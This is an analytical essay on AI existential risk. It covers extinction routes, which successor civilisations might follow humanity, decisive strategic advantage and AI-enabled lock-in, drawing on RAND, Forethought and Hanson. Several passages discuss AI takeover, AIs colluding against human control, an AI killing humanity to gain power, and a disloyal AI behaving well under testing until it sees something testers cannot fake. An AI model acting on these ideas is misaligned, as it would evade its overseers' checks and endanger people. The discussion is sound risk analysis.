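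The step from powerlessness to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. A society rich enough to automate everything could feed everyone for a tiny fraction of its income, so people would starve only if nobody with resources chose to help them. There is the same uncertainty about slight concern for humans as after a takeover, except that human owners and officials might still hold some of the wealth. Competition is again the main danger. In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AGIs compete, any account of human survival has to explain why they wouldn't take what people own. If the explanation is that the AGIs care about people, that concern would have to last through many rapid rounds of competition in which it was a disadvantage.

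### War and engineered disease

AI could also help people kill one another. It might make pathogens easier to design, or give commanders false warning of a nuclear attack. Several smaller harms could also combine. Jedlička discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses. A collapse could kill billions and still leave many people alive, especially in places that depended less on distant suppliers.

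Killing the last survivors would be much harder than killing most of humanity. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. It would also spread more slowly as the survivors became scattered, and might never reach some communities. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They could not show that AI could definitely cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, either win people's help or hide what it was doing, and keep itself running without human maintenance.

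States at war usually don't intend to kill everyone, because governments generally want their own populations to survive. Extinction through war would therefore have to be an accident on an extraordinary scale. A terrorist group might want to kill everyone, but it would probably die in its own epidemic before it could find the survivors. An AI would be immune to the disease and could keep searching for people, or build industry that made Earth uninhabitable for them.

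Weaker AI systems might still kill enormous numbers of people in failed attempts to gain power. Redwood Research points out that as the number of rogue AIs grows, one of them is more likely to benefit from a pandemic. But an AI trying to survive would have a reason to wait until machines could run its power stations and make its chips without people.

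## If humanity died, who or what would come next?

An AI that wiped out humanity would probably survive, with no rivals in the solar system. If a war or an epidemic killed everyone and left no working AI, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, aliens might settle our region of space, or it might stay empty. The philosopher William MacAskill gives rough odds for these outcomes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. His figures imply about a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty if no AI remains but most other mammals survive.

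### An AI that remains

MacAskill expects that an AI that had killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes his essay, adds that this civilisation would plausibly stop aliens from settling nearby. It could stop a new species on Earth even more easily, because it could watch the planet for millions of years before any animal became a threat. Heat from its industry might have killed the other mammals anyway.

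The AI might also break down once nobody maintained it, and then the aftermath would look much like that of an epidemic. If it kept running but never left the solar system, aliens could settle the surrounding stars. Whether they took the solar system too would depend on how well the AI could defend it.

### Another species on Earth

If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation. That species would need high intelligence, technology and a culture that builds on what earlier generations learned, and it would have hundreds of millions of years to develop them.

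Complex cells, animals and large brains would already exist, so evolution would not have to start again from nothing. Earth may stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, about sixteen times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out. By Ord's figures, a new species that began expanding into space 500 million years from now could still reach more than nine-tenths of the volume within reach today.

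But the evidence for the 50% figure is thin. MacAskill's only citation for it is his own 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, and only one species has built a technological civilisation. This doesn't show that such a civilisation was likely to arise, because people could only find themselves on a planet where one had. If human intelligence depended on a very improbable accident, a billion years might not be long enough for a second one.

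*Better Futures* also warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. The estimate therefore applies much better to a disease that infects only humans than to a disaster that ruins the climate.

### Aliens who expand

MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. He cites a model of "grabby" civilisations from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). These civilisations spread in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and disappear only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has three inputs: how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, how often grabby civilisations arise, and how fast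 they expand.

The first input comes from a theory that evolution may have to pass several "hard steps" on the way from dead matter to a civilisation. Each step would usually take far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of hard steps. With six steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

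Earth's history allows a rough estimate of *n*. On a lucky planet that completes every step, the theory predicts that each step takes the same time on average, and that an equal period is left over at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each interval should last about 5.4 ÷ (*n* + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion habitable years remaining imply about four steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

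If the chance of advanced life rises this steeply with time, most advanced life should appear very late. Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, which would give their planets far more time to complete the steps. Yet humans appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. With six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% of advanced life even if no planet stayed habitable for longer than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity would be among the earliest 1%.

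Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing a deadline for species to evolve. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, species that would have evolved later never will. Any species that sees no other civilisations in the sky must therefore have appeared early.

To estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, Hanson and colleagues treat the present as a typical date for one to begin. They infer from the lack of sightings that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Civilisations that expanded slowly would be visible as discs in the sky, typically much wider than the full Moon. One that expanded at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its own light did, so few observers would have time to see it coming.

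On these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expanded too, they would meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity died out, the aliens would have to cross the whole distance themselves, which by the paper's method would take about twice as long, or roughly 400 million to 4 billion years. At the early end of that range, they could arrive before another intelligent species had evolved on Earth.

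In this model, some civilisation eventually takes nearly every region. MacAskill's 50% therefore makes sense only if he has considerable doubts about the model, and there are good reasons for doubt. Hanson and colleagues call it plausibly over-simplified. It also assumes that people would recognise an alien region if they saw one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without obvious signs, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming. That would undermine the model's estimate of how fast civilisations expand but not of when they meet, because slower civilisations in the model start closer together and so meet just as soon.

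### Life may simply be rare

A simpler explanation for the empty sky is that life hardly ever begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the absence of visible aliens seems puzzling only because people have been overconfident in their estimates. The usual method, the Drake equation, estimates how many civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor.

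A made-up example from the paper shows why this misleads. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be almost impossible. But if a computer repeatedly picks the nine factors at random from that range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

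Sandberg and colleagues argue that nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet to within a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Allowing for this, and for the lack of any sign of aliens, they put the chance that humanity is alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the Milky Way, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures use only searches of nearby stars for signals as evidence. The high ones also count the absence of alien settlers, which assumes that settling the galaxy is possible and that some civilisations would do it. They stress that these figures describe the state of scientific knowledge and do not measure how common life is.

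The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hanson and colleagues also think civilisations are extremely rare, with about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies. Even on their model, we should expect the Milky Way to have ever had another civilisation only if more than ten thousand fail to become grabby for each one that succeeds. The papers disagree mainly about whether anyone lives beyond the Milky Way.

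The best argument that aliens would come next is that humanity arrived early in the universe's history. Our early arrival would be less surprising if small, long-lived stars were bad places for life, and many astronomers suspect that flares and other hazards make their planets uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take a different path there, for instance on worlds covered by ocean. Their argument also depends on the hard-steps theory holding across the universe and on several assumptions about how aliens behave. The case that aliens are rare needs fewer assumptions, because it relies only on the fact that we don't know how life begins.

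If the chance of being alone in the observable universe is 39–85%, the chance that somebody else is out there now is 15–61%. MacAskill's 50% is towards the top of that range. Some of those aliens would never expand or would be too far away to arrive, which is a reason for a lower figure, but civilisations that have yet to evolve are a reason for a higher one.

### Nobody, and what extinction would cost

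If *s* is the chance that another species from Earth rebuilds civilisation, and *a* is the chance that aliens settle the region if no such species does, then the chance that it stays empty is:

*E* = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*)

If both chances are 50%, *E* is 25%. MacAskill puts *s* above 50%, which would make *E* slightly lower. If every living thing on Earth died, *s* would be zero and *E* would rise to 50%. The table shows that *E* depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well.

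| Another species rebuilds civilisation | Aliens settle the region otherwise | The region stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 20% | 72% |

If another civilisation would probably take humanity's place, most of what extinction would destroy is this civilisation in particular. MacAskill says that preventing extinction mainly affects who occupies this part of the universe, and has less effect on whether anyone does. People who worry about the very long term often treat extinction instead as the loss of any civilisation at all.

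Suppose a successor's civilisation would be worth *r* times as much as humanity's. The share of long-run value lost through extinction is then:

loss = 1 − *r* × (1 − *E*)

If successors would be just as good (*r* = 1) and *E* is 25%, extinction loses only a quarter of the long-run value. This matches MacAskill's remark that preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears, although he doesn't show his calculation. The loss is 62.5% if successors would be half as good as humanity, and zero if they would be a third better. These figures exclude the deaths themselves, which would be just as terrible whoever came later.

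If an AI kills humanity and goes on to expand, *E* is close to zero and the loss is 1 − *r*, which depends only on how good the AI's civilisation would be. Someone who cared only that some civilisation existed would have no long-term reason to prevent the takeover. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers will think an AI civilisation worse than a human one, but he notes that this is a judgement about quality. He sees no strong reason why people who feel able to make that judgement should have no view on whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese dominance.

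### Would AI successors be worthy heirs?

Some people would welcome AI successors as humanity's descendants. Parents don't expect their children to share all their values, and people from a thousand years ago would be appalled by much of modern life. Running on silicon does not make a mind worth less, and digital minds might live longer and understand more than any human could.

Children resemble their parents in ways an AI might not. They inherit human emotions and grow up among people who love them. An AI could be far more intelligent than its makers and share none of this, so its intelligence alone does not make it a good successor.

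For many people, the answer depends on whether the AI would be conscious. If it felt nothing, it could fill the galaxy with advanced engineering that nobody would enjoy. Nobody knows whether intelligence on that scale requires consciousness. Consciousness might arise in any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts, or it might be a peculiarity of how animal brains evolved.

A conscious AI could still care about the wrong things. It might turn whole galaxies into copies of some object that its training happened to reward. Evolved aliens might have more in common with people, because they could have developed some form of care through raising young and living in groups. But current AI systems, unlike aliens, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Partial overlap with human values could even make things worse. An AI indifferent to feelings would have no reason to be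 cruel, but one that cared about them in a distorted way might create suffering on purpose.

An essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* questions the common belief that humans, given time and favourable conditions, would come to agree about what is good, while AIs and aliens would not. If the best futures are a very small share of the possible ones, shared human preferences are probably too weak to lead everyone to them. People would need some other reason to agree, such as strong arguments or how good experiences feel, and that reason might also move other minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or many humans, AIs and aliens would. A future run by other humans could also be a great disappointment if almost nobody converged. An AI might be a good heir if many did, though one that felt nothing could not learn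 from how good experiences feel.

Others hold that killing humanity would be a wrong no successor could make up for, because the happiness of later beings would not compensate the eight billion people who lost their lives. People who think this can still welcome AI descendants who arrive peacefully, for example if humans chose to have fewer children over many centuries while digital minds multiplied.

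Someone who judges actions only by their results might reply that trillions of good future lives would outweigh eight billion deaths. That reply requires confidence that the successors' lives would be good, and the killing would be evidence that they would not be. If an AI already in full control refused to give up the tiny share of sunlight that people need, it would show that it gave other minds almost no weight. The evidence would be weaker if the AI killed people while still fighting for control.

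## Will one actor pull ahead of all the others?

Nobody can take control of the world without first getting far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to make this possible a decisive strategic advantage. A lead in AI could grow into one through faster research, faster economic growth, capturing a government, or reaching the resources of space first. The leader would have to use its advantage before rivals caught up or combined against it. The top AI models are now weeks apart, and China is months behind the United States, so today's leads would be decisive only if progress became much faster or the leader could stop others from copying it.

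### When AI speeds up AI research

Once AI speeds up its own development, a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Suppose a follower makes every improvement the leader makes, but some time later, and the amount of research each one's AI can do keeps doubling at a steady rate. If the follower is behind by a time *L* and each doubling takes a time *d*, then:

leader's research capacity ÷ follower's research capacity = 2^(*L*/*d*)

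| Time per doubling | Advantage from a seven-week lead | Advantage from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| One month | 3 times | 128 times |
| One week | 128 times | Over a billion times |

The ratio between the leader and the follower stays the same as long as the doubling time does. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. The ratio would grow if each doubling took less time than the one before. But if improvements became harder to find, each doubling would take longer and the ratio would shrink.

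There are reasons to expect the slower pattern of AI progress. Each equal gain in performance has usually required multiplying the computing power used in training. Today's models also need an enormous number of operations to produce a single word. This weakens some early theorists' argument that an AI could improve itself within hours or even seconds because chips perform billions of operations per second. If training a successor takes three to six months, a company with a seven-week lead can't finish one new generation before its rivals reach its present level. But the software tools around a model can improve faster, and an AI that kept learning as it worked might not need retraining at all.

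The leader would also have to turn better AI into control over its rivals. Breaking into their computers might be the quickest way, since the leader could then delete their models or plant small errors that held up their research for months. Winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would probably take too long. But a cyberattack might fail, because the rivals would have AI nearly as good to defend them. Strong security therefore makes it less likely that any single actor will win, even a well-behaved AI trying to disable a dangerous one.

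### Growth that speeds up with size

A country might also get ahead peacefully. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could grow to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

National economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. However, according to the essay, most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

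In the essay's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If *Y* is output, *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant, then d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which gives:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40, and they don't trade or share technology. If growth is exponential, both grow at 3% a year. If growth is superexponential, A starts at 3% and B at 2%, and each country's growth rate rises with its own output.

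| Year | Output of A and B, exponential growth | A's share | Output of A and B, faster-than-exponential growth | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 108 and 72 | 60% | 150 and 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 146 and 97 | 60% | 600 and 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 159 and 106 | 60% | 6,000 and 118 | 98% |

B does nothing wrong in this example, and its economy nearly triples. It still becomes almost irrelevant.

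The formula would give A infinite output a few months after year 33, so some physical limit must stop the growth before then. If that limit were an output of 6,000 for each country, B would reach it around year 50, about 17 years after A, and the two would be equal again. To keep its lead, A would have to use those 17 years to take something B could not get later, such as most of the Sun's energy.

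### Trade and copying

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States alone might reach it through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar change would raise the American share to about 70%.

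No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But if doing so reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and a country with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the rest. That country could threaten to cut off trade to negotiate favourable terms, or withdraw gradually. If its economy were doubling every year, it might recover quickly enough to think the loss worthwhile.

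Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy its products and take them apart, hire its engineers, or train their own models on its AI's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods.

The leader might even export the technology itself. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by advising German manufacturers on how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The new robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might also keep most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but this would reduce American companies' revenue and might send their customers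 to Chinese competitors.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI did the research, because there would be no human researchers to leak them and no way to place a human spy. The reader thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If rivals took a month or two to copy a machine, it might already be obsolete.

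That reply is convincing about research, but less so about products that the leader sells abroad. A country that kept all its best technology at home would lose much of the benefit of having it. Where the factories are might matter less if American companies owned them, as European companies once owned mines and railways in Africa and India. But host governments could seize the factories.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. In the most likely case it describes, the United States and its allies act as a bloc and extend existing restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

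Members of such a bloc might prefer not to try to outgrow everyone else if they foresaw that some of them could be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions from breaking away. A shared ideology might also hold an alliance together.

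A company would find it harder still. In the essay's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. Nine doublings would take the company past everyone else combined. If its monopoly lasted only nine more months, its machines would have to double every month. Davidson expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI arrived, though he later found faster doubling more plausible because AI might first go through a period of rapid improvement in software. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene as the company's industrial power grew.

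### Seizing a government

Davidson also studies whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize power over a country or even the world. A coup usually needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI did their jobs and obeyed whoever controlled it, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate. The danger would be greatest if one official or company executive could secretly decide whose orders the AI followed.

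A group that seized one country in a coup would still be far from controlling the world, but the coup would make that country better at outgrowing others. Competing companies spread technology because each wants to sell it, and voters may object to becoming poorer to dominate friendly democracies. A small group that controlled the government and the economy could block the sales and ignore the voters. Other countries could still form a larger trading bloc or go to war before the country got too far ahead.

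### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

If no actor came to dominate Earth, the contest could continue in space. Some writers on space governance divide the contest for dominance into three stages. First, one actor might dominate Earth through superintelligence or self-copying machines. If none did, one might dominate the solar system by being the first to build a Dyson swarm. After that, one might try to reach the rest of the galaxy before anyone else. A rough guess from this field is that the long-run future has about a 70% chance of being settled at the Earth stage, a 30% chance at the solar stage, and almost no chance at the galactic stage.

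The argument for the solar stage depends on early investment. Suppose an actor spends $500 million on its first solar collectors and uses their power to make more. By one estimate, it would have about 80 times its original collecting area after four years, so a rival starting then would have to spend about $40 billion to match it. After five years, it would have 150 times the original area, and matching it would cost $75 billion. A large state could afford either sum, but might not be able to build and launch the equipment quickly enough. If the collecting area kept doubling every eight months, matching it after ten years would cost more than $15 trillion.

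The leader might also hide its project by describing it as asteroid mining, working on the far side of the Sun, or turning its thin collectors edge-on to Earth so that telescopes would miss them. The writer who proposes this gives it only about a 20% chance of working, and even then it would not work for long.

A head start alone doesn't give one actor all of the Sun's energy. In one simulated race, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years. With energy doubling every eight months, that lead equals a head start of about a year and a half. If the two then divided the sunlight in proportion, the leader would get five-sixths of it, and the rival would still have hundreds of millions of times as much as Earth receives. To win outright, the leader would have to destroy the rival's collectors or block their light by building closer to the Sun. The rival could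 respond by building even closer, until the collectors became too hot to work.

Critics of the argument doubt that such a head start would arise. Anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could probably build them on Earth too, and every power with the technology would want to expand immediately rather than wait a year while a competitor grew. Davidson has suggested that Earth has so much room for growth that one actor might already have a decisive advantage before the solar stage began. Critics also object that the project would need a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be very hard to hide. Supporters reply that a country losing on Earth might still win by putting far more of its wealth into space than its rivals thought sensible.

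These objections weaken the claim that an outsider could win in secret, but space still matters because a country already far ahead on Earth could use that lead to claim most of the Sun's energy. Forethought says that even if each country took space resources in proportion to its economy, a temporary 90% share of the world economy could become permanent. Whether a country with 60% could take more than its share depends on how much others resisted and whether early arrivals could keep later ones out.

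An actor would have a worse chance of pulling ahead later, by expanding into the galaxy. If it sent a probe to another star without first controlling the Sun's energy, the journey would be slow or take a lot of resources. If it used a laser to push the probe, a rival with a Dyson swarm could block the beam. And if several actors each had a large part of the swarm, they could all launch fast probes in different directions, and none would be likely to reach most stars first.

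### When rivals combine

An actor that is stronger than each of its rivals may still not pull ahead if the rivals can work together. Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's output and two rivals have 30% each. The leader grows faster than either rival if they stay separate, but if they trade as one economy, they have 60% and can outgrow the leader.

The rivals also have to combine in time. With the growth formula and the value of *k* from the table above, the leader's output would equal the rivals' combined output after about 33 years, when the leader would produce 120 and each rival 60. After that, even an alliance of the rivals would grow more slowly than the leader. If growth were ten times as fast, they would have a little over three years to agree to combine.

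In strategy games such as *Civilization*, larger empires gain land and people that help them grow even larger, so human players often ally against whoever is ahead. European states likewise formed coalitions that repeatedly fought the strongest power in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Historical empires also had trouble controlling distant officials who pursued their own interests. Copies of one AI might share the same goals and communicate much faster than those officials could, so an AI-run power could keep growing well beyond the size at which human empires became unmanageable.

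AI might also help the rivals cooperate. Their systems could detect the leader's growth early and work out an agreement quickly. A coalition therefore looks like a strong defence if the leader needs decades to pull far ahead, but a weak one if it needs only months.

### Eight scenarios from RAND

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible results of AGI's arrival, based on existing research and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. Their main question is whether one actor leads development or several are in a close race.

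| Scenario | Who ends up ahead | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies | Allies jointly restrict access to chips, and AI does not favour attack over defence |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about equally | AGI remains too expensive for almost everyone else |
| The Wild Frontier | Nobody | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
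| The Corked Bottle | Nobody | An accident leads to a treaty that both great powers partly evade |
| The New '90s | The United States | AI favours attack, so the government takes control of it, and rivals fall more than a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | AGI makes surveillance and central control more effective |
| The AGI Coup | A coalition of AIs | Safeguards fail and the AIs work together |
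| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody | China fears falling behind permanently and takes military risks |

Pavel and colleagues chose these eight scenarios for their potential impact, so the number in which somebody wins doesn't indicate how likely a winner is. A country can lead without having a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was by far the strongest country in the 1990s, but it couldn't have taken control of Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons. Of the eight, The AGI Coup comes closest to a single winner, because people become too dependent on the AIs to switch them off.

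In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, a lead in AI causes a conflict before the lead becomes decisive. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's in 1941, when Japanese leaders facing American sanctions chose war over decline. A false belief about AGI could have the same effect as a true one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly warn that states may race dangerously because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

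### What has happened to leads so far

If advances in AI kept speeding up AI research, even a short lead would be dangerous. There are signs of faster progress, but they don't show that this feedback loop has begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. People could have made those improvements without much help from AI. A self-sustaining process should keep accelerating even if companies stop adding researchers and chips. A single speedup can't establish that, especially since it happened while the industry was growing rapidly.

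Individual models now hold the lead only briefly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaced its own top model could have led for longer.

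Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best ones have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that wanted to dominate the world would therefore have to do so within months, or find a way to stop ideas from spreading.

The evidence for a single leader is stronger among countries than among companies. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so it has at least once been as long as The New '90s requires. Because American companies can keep overtaking one another while their country stays ahead, a national government, or someone who seized one, is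 a more plausible winner than any one company. But the index can rank only models that someone has tested. If a company kept its best AI for its own research, rivals could appear close behind while the real gap was growing.

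## Could a winner keep control for millions of years?

To keep control for millions of years, a winner would have to last far longer than past regimes. Hitler planned a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. If a regime typically survives for a century, its annual chance of failing would have to be about 14,000 times lower for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

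AI might let a winner keep control that long. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They make a strong case that a ruler could preserve a record of its goals and defeat any rivals on Earth. It is less clear that AI systems would keep the same goals as they continued to learn.

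### Keeping a record of the goal

Written laws and scriptures contain too little information to settle every new question. The Bible doesn't mention organ transplants, for example, and the people who wrote it are no longer alive to ask. A ruler with AGI could consult a stored mind, either a digital copy of the ruler's own brain or an AI that had spent years questioning the founders about difficult cases.

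Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a machine stores three copies of each digit and uses the value that most copies share. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. The machine can correct a copy that disagrees with the other two, so errors don't build up. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

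The method works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the ruler would need copies in many places. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and the ruler rebuilt failed sites at the end of each year, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. A worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could still destroy all of them at once.

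### Making AI systems follow it

A perfect record doesn't guarantee that the systems acting on it will stay loyal. A governing AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might cause value drift, a gradual change in its goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest using fresh copies of the original AI to check the experienced ones. Before an important decision, the institution would start several copies from the stored version and give each the same evidence in a different order. If the order changed their verdicts, something would be wrong. Systems doing routine work could return to a tested state every day. Those that needed long experience, such as researchers, would have to get each new design approved by copies that had spent much less time on the problem.

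In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies this method to a constitution. A ruler could train an AGI to enforce the constitution, make every military and police robot obey it, and reload the original AGI to check that later versions still follow it. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. But a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something that the testers could not fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them. To catch it, the institution would have to supervise it closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or read its intentions from its internal workings. Researchers can interpret only small parts of today's AI models.

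If a cautious institution found that a particular argument kept turning its AI systems against the original goal, it could train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could also forbid philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that no new questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues note that repeatedly resetting and testing minds might be seriously wrong if those minds can be harmed, but an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

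### Why earlier rulers lost power

Past rulers lost power, or saw their successors change course, for reasons that AI might remove.

| Cause of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AI does not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| Revolt | Soldiers joined a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials |
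| Foreign conquest | Spain conquered the Aztecs | A world ruler would have no foreign enemies on Earth |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | At technological maturity, there would be almost nothing left to invent |

Immortality could help a dictator avoid succession, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it might not extend a dictator's rule by much. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that *AGI and Lock-in* cites, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. A dictator who did not age would still need protection from coups and invasions.

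A ruler could prevent revolts by assigning a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and an economy with AGI could be much richer than today's.

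Such close surveillance might be unnecessary. A ruler would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a comparable army or leaving for space without permission. MacAskill adds that most beings in such a world would probably be AIs, which their makers could design to support the regime. If that made a dictator certain that nobody would ever rebel, the dictator would not need to spy on anyone.

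### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI is available and that the ruler already has uncontested military and economic dominance, wants to keep it, and will make sacrifices for stability. They claim only that lasting control would be feasible, and leave open whether anyone would choose it.

The ruler would not need superintelligence. It could use slow and expensive methods to make its AI systems loyal, because it would have no competitors. But *AGI and Lock-in* does not examine whether an AI that had seized power against people's wishes could build a stable institution. Such an AI would face much the same problem as a human ruler, since it would have to make sure its copies and successors kept its goals.

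Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that control could last for millions of years on Earth, because a ruler could achieve this by stopping economic growth and technological progress. For control to last billions of years, the society would have to move into space before the ageing Sun made Earth uninhabitable. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They put the chance that this is possible at 20% or more, and warn that there may be surprises in physics over such periods.

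### The arithmetic of staying in power

If the chance of losing control in a year is a small constant *h*, the chance of keeping control for *T* years is:

*P* = exp(−*hT*)

For at least an even chance of lasting a million years, *hT* can be at most about 0.69, so *h* can be at most about 7 in 10 million per year. For a billion years, *h* can be at most about 7 in 10 billion per year.

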